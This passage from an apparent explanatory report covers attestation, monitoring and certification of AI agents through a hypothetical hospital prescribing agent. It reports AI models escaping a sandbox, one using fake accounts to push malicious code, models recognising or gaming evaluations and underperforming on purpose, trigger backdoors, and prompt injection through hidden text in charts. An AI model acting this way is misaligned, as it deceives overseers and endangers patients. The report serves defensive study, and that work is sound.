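The hospital's agent could start afresh for each patient, as the email gateway does for each message. Reloading the weights every time would take too long, so the program that runs the model would have to stay on and would need regular restarts or its own measurement.

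The simplest way to stop an agent from editing its own settings is to make its configuration read-only. The agent can still propose changes, but they take effect only after the pharmacists and the auditor sign a new manifest. If the agent needs memory, though, that memory has to stay writable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, recommends recording where each memory came from, what it may influence and how to undo its effects. With those records, the hospital could remove everything the agent learned from a malicious document without erasing the rest of its memory.

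#### Expiry and revocation

Thomas and colleagues outline, but have not built, a design for a system spread over several machines. Each time a machine passes the verifier's check, the verifier issues it a short-lived certificate for a new key. Other machines refuse to deal with it once the certificate expires, and a thief who copies the key can use it only until then. The design requires the machines' clocks to agree roughly.

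The hospital should apply this to the credential that lets the agent read charts and submit drafts. Taking back the key to the weights would achieve little, because a running server has already decrypted them.

Suppose each successful check renews the credential for 20 minutes, which leaves five minutes' slack if a check runs late. Tampering begins on average 7.5 minutes after the last successful check, so without revocation the agent can continue for another 12.5 minutes, or about 42 actions. If the ordering system revokes the credential as soon as a check fails, the average falls to 25 actions. If an intruder blocks the revocation notice, the credential still expires on schedule, because expiry doesn't depend on a notice.

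How recent a verdict must be depends on the decision. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside systems, examines whether a verdict is still valid for a particular decision, given how quickly that decision must be made. The hospital might accept a ten-minute-old check for a vitamin order but require a new one before an opioid order.

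#### Sealing again after an update

Each approved update needs a new seal, and the order of the steps matters:

1. The pharmacists and the auditor approve the new manifest and image.
2. The auditor adds the new reference values to the verifier.
3. Each server restarts and goes through the launch check again.
4. The auditor retires the old values, and credentials issued to the old version expire.

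Between steps 2 and 4, both versions pass. That avoids an outage during a routine update, but if the old version has a dangerous fault, the auditor should retire it first and let the doctors write orders themselves until the servers restart.

The gateway's signing key works only with the approved register values, so every update that changes those values requires a new key. Somebody must then revoke the old key's certificate or let it expire. Thomas and colleagues describe an alternative in which an administrator signs a new usage policy for the existing key. This makes updates easier, but the administrator must never use the same signing key to approve policies for two keys with different purposes, since someone could then apply one key's policy to the other.

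#### Rechecking remote tools

The hospital can't measure a tool on another company's server, but it can test the tool's behaviour. Chen and colleagues record a trusted tool's responses to a bank of test requests at approval. Later, their program secretly picks some of those requests, sends them again and compares the responses. In one experiment, a tool's behaviour changed while its description stayed the same. The change corrupted 15 of an agent's 16 tasks, and checking reduced this to nine. The agent's recorded success rate was the same either way, so the hospital could not have detected the problem from failed tasks.

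Two altered tools always passed because no test request triggered the difference. This method also can't detect a tool that copies patients' data elsewhere while returning the usual answers.

The hospital should recheck all the remote tools its agent uses, because there are only a few and checking only those that have changed before could miss many changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the MCP registry for 89 days and found that three quarters of the regularly observed entries never changed. But rechecking the 5% with the most past changes caught only about 27% of the previously seen servers that changed next. It caught only 13–17% of all the servers that changed, because many were new and had no history.

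### Attesting a single response

Instead of asking whether a server is sound at the moment, a user can ask for evidence about one answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a system for users who want to know whether a developer's agent really runs the safety filter, or guardrail, that the developer advertises. It works as follows:

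1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which records its measurement, m.
2. The developer then loads the private agent. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so its prompt can stay secret.
3. The wrapper passes the user's request, x, to the agent and applies the guardrail before releasing the response, r.
4. The wrapper hashes the request and response together, and the TEE signs that hash with the measurement.
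5. The user checks the signature, calculates the expected measurement from the public code, and hashes the request and response again.

In symbols, the evidence is:

d = Hash(x, r)
σ = Sign_TEE(m, d)

If the developer alters the guardrail, m changes, and if they alter the response after the guardrail has approved it, d no longer matches. In simulated attacks, the check detected all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed evidence and all 100 changes to the response.

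Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25–38% slower. Generating a response to an ordinary chat request, for example, took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing took another 98 milliseconds, and the user could verify the result in five milliseconds. Signing the hospital's 200 actions would add about 20 seconds an hour. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE had to hold the entire software environment in memory. A hospital that already runs a large model in a TEE would not face the same increase.

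Jin and colleagues warn that this does not prove safety, because the guardrail can make mistakes and a developer can study its public code to find ways past it. They add that the unmeasured agent might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, and suggest limiting what the developer loads later to text such as prompts. The agent in their tests used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the evidence covered the call to that service but not the model behind it.

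The hospital should put the agent's prompt inside the measured program along with the dose filter. The line about kidney function is missing from the prompt, so leaving the prompt unmeasured would defeat the purpose.

A signature on each response doesn't fully close the check-to-use gap, because the measurement m still describes the wrapper as the TEE loaded it. If a malicious request corrupts the wrapper in memory an hour later, the TEE will keep signing the original m beside whatever hash the wrapper supplies. The evidence connects a response to a launch, but the hospital still needs repeated measurement or short-lived processes to know what happened in between.

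### Attesting a single action

Even an intact agent may act on a fact that is no longer true. A patient may have started another drug since the agent read the chart. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes that an agent have no power to carry out a high-risk action until independent sources have confirmed the relevant facts. Prescribing a controlled drug is one of its examples:

1. The agent declares that it wants to prescribe the drug. A central hub returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the confirmations it needs.
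2. The agent asks the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and the register of prescribing licences. Each checks one condition and signs its answer, the request's identifier and an expiry time with its own key.
3. The hub checks that every confirmation is present, correctly signed, current and about this request.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the confirmed facts. If they satisfy it, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a permission limited to that action. Otherwise it refuses.

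The agent carries the confirmations, but neither it nor the hub can forge them, because each source holds its own key. The identifier stops the agent from using one patient's clearance for another. The hospital would also need to make the identifier refer to a particular patient, drug and dose, or an agent could get clearance for 5 milligrams and then order 50.

Expiry limits the gap between checking these facts and using them, but doesn't remove it. A licensing body might revoke a licence one minute after confirming it. For facts that can change suddenly, the proposal recommends a short expiry or another check immediately before the action. It includes a working demonstration but no measurements of delay or errors, and it acknowledges that the overhead may be too high for routine work. The hub also can't verify that a source's signed answer is true.

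The hospital could add its auditor as a fourth source. The auditor would confirm that the server had passed a measurement within the past minute, so the hub would refuse a prescription from an altered agent even if the interaction service and the licence register approved it.

Other proposals combine action records with evidence about the machine. *Proof of Execution* (2026) puts the permission for an action, its effect, the history before it and an attestation in one record. An individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026) describes how a verifier could judge a signed action record together with hardware evidence from the machine that produced it. Without the hardware evidence, a compromised machine could sign a false account of its actions.

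### Runtime evidence and the seal

Some companies and researchers now argue that evidence from a running system matters more than approval beforehand. OPAQUE (2026) argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. It cites a cybersecurity test, run with some safeguards deliberately reduced, in which OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The measurement taken at launch could still have matched the approved configuration throughout the incident.

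OPAQUE sells products for collecting such evidence, but the argument is sound within its limits. OPAQUE's answer is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open format for records of what an AI agent ran and did. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the format.

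A sample record on the project's page for TRACE version 0.1 contains a hash of the model's weights, the processor's measurement of the running environment, a hash of the policy, whether the system enforced that policy, the number of tool calls and a hash of them, and the verifier's judgement. TRACE doesn't replace the launch seal, because the record of tool calls is credible only if the approved software wrote it. The measurement and the verifier's judgement are meant to establish that.

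Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) compares the record to a receipt. A receipt comes after the event, so it can help the hospital investigate a bad order but not block it. Mboizi's *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the record doesn't show that a decision was correct or safe. It adds that TRACE doesn't protect a TEE from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

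The research case for runtime evidence is stronger. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) studies agents on shared supercomputers. An attacker can hide instructions in a data file, and an agent that reads them may use its legitimate permissions to send private data elsewhere. The agent's weights, prompt and code are unchanged, so their hashes still match the approved values.

The AEGIS system gives each agent a signed list of the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, with limits on how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records what the agent does and sends signed evidence to a separate verifier every second. AEGIS slows the agent, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it or shuts it down, depending on how serious a violation is.

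AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, half the checking interval, because the researchers started each attack halfway through an interval. For each attack type, the median amount of data that left before detection was at most 519 bytes. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time, and 42 legitimate actions caused no false alarms. The samples are small, though, and the monitor slowed file reading by 28% in a test that only read files.

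Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can miss anything its list of permissions fails to restrict, and that it assumes the kernel hasn't been compromised. So the hospital needs more than attestation of behaviour. If an intruder corrupts the kernel, the monitor may report perfect behaviour. If an engineer cuts the line about kidney function from the prompt, the agent will open the same charts and use the same tools as before, so AEGIS would miss the change, but the launch check would reject the altered prompt.

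| Failure | Seal at launch | Repeated measurement | Checks on behaviour and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shortens the prompt before the agent starts | Catches it | Catches it | Probably miss it |
| An intruder corrupts the kernel at noon | Misses it | Usually catches it at the next check | Unreliable, because the kernel supplies their data |
| Hidden text in a chart tells the agent to send records away | Misses it | Misses it, because no code changes | Catch the forbidden connection |
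| The agent saves a harmful note in its memory | Misses it | Catches it only if the check covers memory | Catch it if the note leads to a forbidden action |
| A remote tool starts returning a wrong dose limit | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it if an independent source checks the dose |

Runtime records also need a statement, sealed beforehand, of what they should contain. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a statement for systems of several agents, listing which channels the system will record and which it won't. While the agents work, separate programs outside their control record every call to a model or tool, every message, every change to memory and every task that one agent passes to another. They also number the entries in each channel to expose deletions. The design has not been tested, but the principle would be easy for the hospital to adopt. If the hospital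 commits in its sealed manifest to recording every tool call, and the log skips from entry 411 to entry 413, an investigator will know that a record is missing. Without that commitment and the numbering, the investigator could not tell a deleted record from a call that never happened.

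## What a valid seal says about behaviour

If the hospital's agent passes the launch check and every measurement after it, the hospital has good evidence that this is the agent the pharmacists evaluated. The seal links that evaluation's results to the right system, but adds no evidence that the agent is safe.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the pharmacists gave the agent 3,000 charts, chosen independently and at random from the adult wards, and found no dangerous drafts. The agent's true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, and setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

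(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
p ≈ 0.001

So the pharmacists can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on at most about 0.1% of such charts. (When n tests produce no failures, the bound is about 3/n.) A million similar charts could still produce about 1,000 dangerous drafts, and at 200 drafts an hour the agent would reach a million in about seven months. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

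The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the 3,000 charts came from only 100 patients, and the agent always did equally well or badly on the same patient, the pharmacists would in effect have run only 100 tests, and the bound would be about 3%. The result also applies only to charts like the ones they used. If none came from the children's ward, the agent could fail on every child and still have passed every test.

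Some more invented figures show how the seal helps. Suppose the approved agent fails on 0.1% of charts and an altered one fails on 5%. In the earlier example, 10% of servers had been altered before any check, and about 0.2% of those that passed an outside check. The overall failure rates are then:

Without the check: 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%
With the check: 0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 5% ≈ 0.11%

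The check removes most of the risk from altered agents. But even perfect attestation could not bring the failure rate below 0.1%, because the approved agent itself fails that often.

### Signing the model, the test and the score together

A vendor could test one model and attach the score to another. Even an honest vendor might mix up two versions. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by running the evaluation itself inside a TEE:

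1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The TEE starts from a public image and creates a key pair. It attests to the image and the public key together.
3. The vendor and the auditor check that attestation, then encrypt their material so that only the TEE can read it. The vendor never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.
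4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the test program from interfering with the measurements.
5. The TEE signs one overall score together with hashes of everything that produced it, and publishes the result in a transparency log.

In simplified form, the signed result is:

result = Sign_TEE(Hash(model) ‖ Hash(test program) ‖ Hash(test data) ‖ score)

When the model later answers a user, the TEE can sign the prompt, the response, the model's hash and the score together. The user can then check that the answer came from a model with that score.

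Schnabl and colleagues tried this with 500 prompts for each of three standard tests. They compared a compressed model in Amazon's TEE with an uncompressed version on a graphics chip:

| Measure | In the TEE | On a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

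The TEE version had an overhead of about 48 times, compared with the 21.7 times mentioned earlier for an ordinary processor without the TEE. The versions differed by only one toxic response in 500, which is too small a difference to tell which is safer.

The design is weakest where it lets a vendor test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. Schnabl and colleagues treat the test as a valid approximation, but the attestation shows only the compressed model's origin, not that the two models behave alike. In their own results, the two models' scores on the knowledge questions differ by 7.5 percentage points. The hospital should insist on a test of the version it will run, including the prompt and the dose filter, so that the signed result contains the manifest's root, 372, and not just a hash of the weights.

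The signature also doesn't show how good the test is, since an easy test produces a valid signed score too. Because the questions are secret, the hospital can't judge their difficulty and has to rely on the regulator who agreed to them.

### Examining the system again after approval

A signed evaluation describes the agent on the day of the test. Elahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose repeating the examination for as long as the system is in use. In their design, called SFAIR, the regulator keeps a copy of the approved system. At random times, SFAIR sends the same randomly chosen inputs to the copy and the deployed system, and marks each answer as a pass or a fail. It then compares the two sets of marks in two ways:

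score = 100 × the share of tests passed, averaged over the properties tested
distance = the number of tests on which the two marks differ

The scores should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The distance is needed because two systems could each pass 80 of 100 tests but fail on completely different ones. Their scores would be the same, but the distance would be 40.

Elahi and colleagues tested SFAIR on a program that detects faces and classifies them by gender. They examined its accuracy, fairness, speed and robustness to small changes in the image, using 100 of the 500 available inputs for each. In 500 examinations of an unaltered system, the deployed version and the copy both averaged 79.83. They then retrained the deployed version with 5% more images. The retrained version averaged 90.06 against the copy's 79.72 and failed the SFAIR examination.

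So SFAIR rejected a system for doing better than the approved one. That is the right result for a test of identity, since nobody had approved the retrained version, but it shows that SFAIR detects change and not danger. A regulator would still have to decide whether the new version was acceptable. (SFAIR also has a separate identity check, which would have stopped the examination, so the researchers turned it off for this experiment.)

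Running SFAIR inside TEEs made it only about 0.8% slower. Even if the system passes all 100 tests of a property, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Repeating the examination doesn't lower that bound indefinitely, because the inputs always come from the same 500. SFAIR's monitor on the deployed machine looks for changes in file dates and software versions. Hashes would be better evidence than file dates, which an administrator can reset.

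Keeping an exact copy is also hard for large systems. Elahi and colleagues suggest comparing their test scores with stored ones instead, but warn that a provider might then guess the questions or replay old answers. They consider this a particular problem for language models such as ChatGPT.

The hospital could use SFAIR's random, unannounced tests alongside its seal, for the same reason that fingerprinting is a useful addition to hashes.

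### When a faithful seal misleads

#### A backdoor that was there before approval

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows why tests can miss one. If someone changes a safe program so that its output is unsafe for a single input that the tests don't include, every test still gives the same result as before.

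Suppose somebody trained the hospital's model to multiply the dose by ten whenever a chart contains a certain eight-letter string. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 3,000 ordinary charts are very unlikely to include the right one. If the backdoor was in the weights when the pharmacists approved them, the approved hash is that of the backdoored model. Removing the backdoor without getting a new seal would then make the agent fail attestation.

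The seal becomes useful again if someone discovers the trigger. The hospital can then tell from its attestation records which servers loaded those weights and on which days, and the pharmacists will know which drafts to review.

#### A filter that ran but didn't work

Jin and colleagues warned that their signed responses prove only that a guardrail ran. Suppose the hospital's dose filter compares every order with the adult limit. An order for a small child can be under that limit and still be five times too high. The filter runs, the TEE signs a truthful record that it ran, and the order goes through.

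The pharmacists can test the filter separately by giving it 300 orders they know to be dangerous. If it blocks them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. Multiplying this bound by the agent's failure rate could underestimate how many dangerous orders get past both, because the filter may be worst at catching the mistakes the agent tends to make.

#### A model that recognises the test

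The 0.1% bound assumes that the agent treats a test chart like a real one, and newer models may not. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside the model and judged whether they were connected to a concrete choice it made. It reported such a connection in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in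 which direction.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. A model might also deliberately underperform. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model could hide dangerous abilities to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its current methods detect.

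A valid seal can't show why a model behaved well in an evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI evaluation, the earlier Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The weights that produced the good results have the same hash under either explanation.

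Suppose, as a worst case, that the agent recognises 96% of the pharmacists' 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 tests then provide information about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound on dangerous drafts rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or 25,000 in a million. The real figure may be much lower, because AISI's result comes from alignment evaluations and an old patient chart may look much more like ordinary work. The figure would also be lower if the agent suspected tests on the wards and behaved well there too.

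Running the test in a TEE doesn't help, because a model that recognises the questions gets the same score and the TEE signs it. The hospital could instead run the agent on live charts for a few weeks, keep its drafts hidden from doctors, and have pharmacists compare the drafts with the doctors' orders. The agent would then have little to help it tell the trial from real use.

Reading the agent's written reasoning might also reveal that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

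### Rice's theorem

Since testing leaves so many gaps, the hospital might prefer a mathematical proof that the agent is safe. Two papers from 2026 argue that no general method can provide one. Both rely on a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never drafts a lethal dose" is both semantic and non-trivial.

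The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone did have a perfect checker for lethal doses. Take any program X and any input w, and write a new program that does the following when it receives a chart:

1. It runs X on w and ignores the chart.
2. If X stops, it drafts a lethal dose.

The new program is safe only if X never stops on w. Anyone could therefore find out whether X stops on w by running the checker on the new program. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every X and w, so the perfect checker can't exist.

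Rice's theorem doesn't cover structural properties, which depend on how a program is written. Gumbau Mezquita's example is whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Whether a file has the approved hash is also a structural property. An auditor can check this for any file, however complicated the program inside it, so the theorem doesn't prevent attestation.

### Two arguments that certification is impossible

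Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, sets out three things that people might want from a method of certifying AI systems:

- Soundness: it never certifies an unsafe system.
- Completeness: it never rejects a safe one, and its certificate covers every possible input.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

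Agarwal argues that a method can have any two of these but not all three, for two separate reasons. The first is computational. Rice's theorem rules out a method that is both sound and complete for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal accepts that the theorem does not cover deployed language models, because they have a fixed context length and limited numerical precision. For these models, the argument relies on a result that checking properties of simple neural networks is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can handle every case unless P equals NP, which is still an open question.

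The second reason is that tests cover only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single setting, θ. In hospital terms, suppose each patient has a kidney-impairment score between 0 and 1, and the agent gives a warning when the score is above θ. The agent counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. A safe agent with θ = 0.04 and an unsafe one with θ = 0.06 behave differently only for scores between 0.04 and 0.06. If no test uses a score in that range, a sound method must reject both agents, including the safe one.

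With n tests, at least one gap between neighbouring test points has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the boundary between safe and unsafe lies in the middle of that gap, the method wrongly rejects every safe agent in half of it, a range of at least:

1 / (2(n + 1))

With nine evenly spaced tests, for example, that range is 0.05 wide.

This second argument is weaker than Agarwal presents it, because the proof covers only methods that ask the system questions. An auditor who can read the setting can see that θ is 0.04. Agarwal's own experiment also relies on reading the system's internals. It uses interval bound propagation, which works out from a network's weights the lowest output it could produce anywhere in a region of inputs. On a small network with 32 hidden units, this method certified a safety property for up to 49% of the region that mattered, which covers infinitely many inputs, without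 testing any of them.

The method gave no verdict for larger parts of the region. Agarwal reads this as confirming the theorem, but it may only reflect the method's rough estimates. The property also may not hold everywhere, since the network was 95% accurate.

Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar three-way limit and extends it to systems that modify themselves. Even if such a system has been certified as safe today, no algorithm can decide in every case, for a broad class of modifications, whether it will still be safe after the next one. This again follows from Rice's theorem, applied to the property "stays safe after the change". Lasting certification in advance is therefore possible only once the system's behaviour stops changing.

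This result supports sealing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it might take impossibly long. A read-only configuration keeps the agent fixed between updates, and the launch check stops a new version from running until someone has approved it. The hospital therefore has to evaluate only one version at a time, rather than predict whether every future version will be safe, though the agent may be unavailable during each evaluation.

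Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass every examination by any fixed, limited method and be unsafe the whole time. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the method will examine and badly on all others, which requires knowing those inputs in advance. If the examiner chooses them secretly and at random, as SFAIR does, a system that is unsafe on most inputs will almost certainly fail. But a model that recognises tests doesn't need to know the inputs in advance, so the hospital has another reason to make its tests look like ordinary work.

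### Whether these results show that the certifier must be outside

Neither paper establishes disjointness. Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, wherever it runs, so if the agent's own software can't decide in general whether programs are safe, the auditor's can't either. Gumbau Mezquita makes this explicit with a chain of AI systems in which each supervises the one before it. If each supervisor is as general as the system it supervises and also modifies itself, adding another supervisor recreates the problem one level up.

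The case for disjointness is that a tampered system can send the same report as an intact one if it controls both the report and the check. These theorems don't support an outside certifier over an inside one, because they rule out a perfect outside judge of behaviour too.

The supervision result also doesn't apply to the hospital's verifier, which only compares hashes and doesn't modify itself.

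### What the hospital can still prove

Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita both leave room for useful guarantees that cover less. Agarwal groups them by which of the three aims they give up:

| What the method gives up | Example | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Solvers such as Marabou | An exact answer for a small network and a precise property, though it may take very long |
| Completeness | Interval bound propagation | A proof for a limited region of inputs, or no verdict |
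| Soundness | Benchmarks and other tests | An estimate for a system of any size, with some risk of passing an unsafe one |

The hospital's best candidate for a proof is the dose filter, because it is small and its inputs are limited. Suppose it handles 400 drugs, 2,000 possible doses, 30 ranges of body weight and 5 levels of kidney function:

400 × 2,000 × 30 × 5 = 120,000,000

At 100,000 combinations a second, a computer could check them all in 20 minutes. The hospital would then know that the filter never passes a dose above the limit in its table, whatever the model drafts. Gumbau Mezquita calls this approach shielding. The check doesn't show that the agent chose the right drug, or that the limits in the table are correct for children.

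A proof like this depends on the seal as much as the pharmacists' tests do. Agarwal notes that formal verification is useful only if the verified network is the one in use, and attestation can establish that. The proof covers one version of the filter, the seal shows that the server loaded that version, and the ordering system has to prevent orders from bypassing the filter.

Agarwal also asks that every safety claim state what it guarantees, what that guarantee covers and what it leaves out. A certificate for the hospital's agent could do this in four lines:

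| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded the approved configuration | The signed root, 372, matches | Changes since the last measurement |
| The filter passes no dose above the limit in its table | A check of all 120 million combinations | Errors in the table, and the choice of drug |
| At most about 0.1% of drafts for adults are dangerous, with 95% confidence | 3,000 independent tests without a failure | Hidden triggers, and different behaviour outside tests |
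| No claim about drafts for children | No tests | Everything |

The last line may be the most useful to a doctor on the children's ward. The hospital could also enforce it by setting the ordering system to reject the agent's drafts for children until the pharmacists have tested them.
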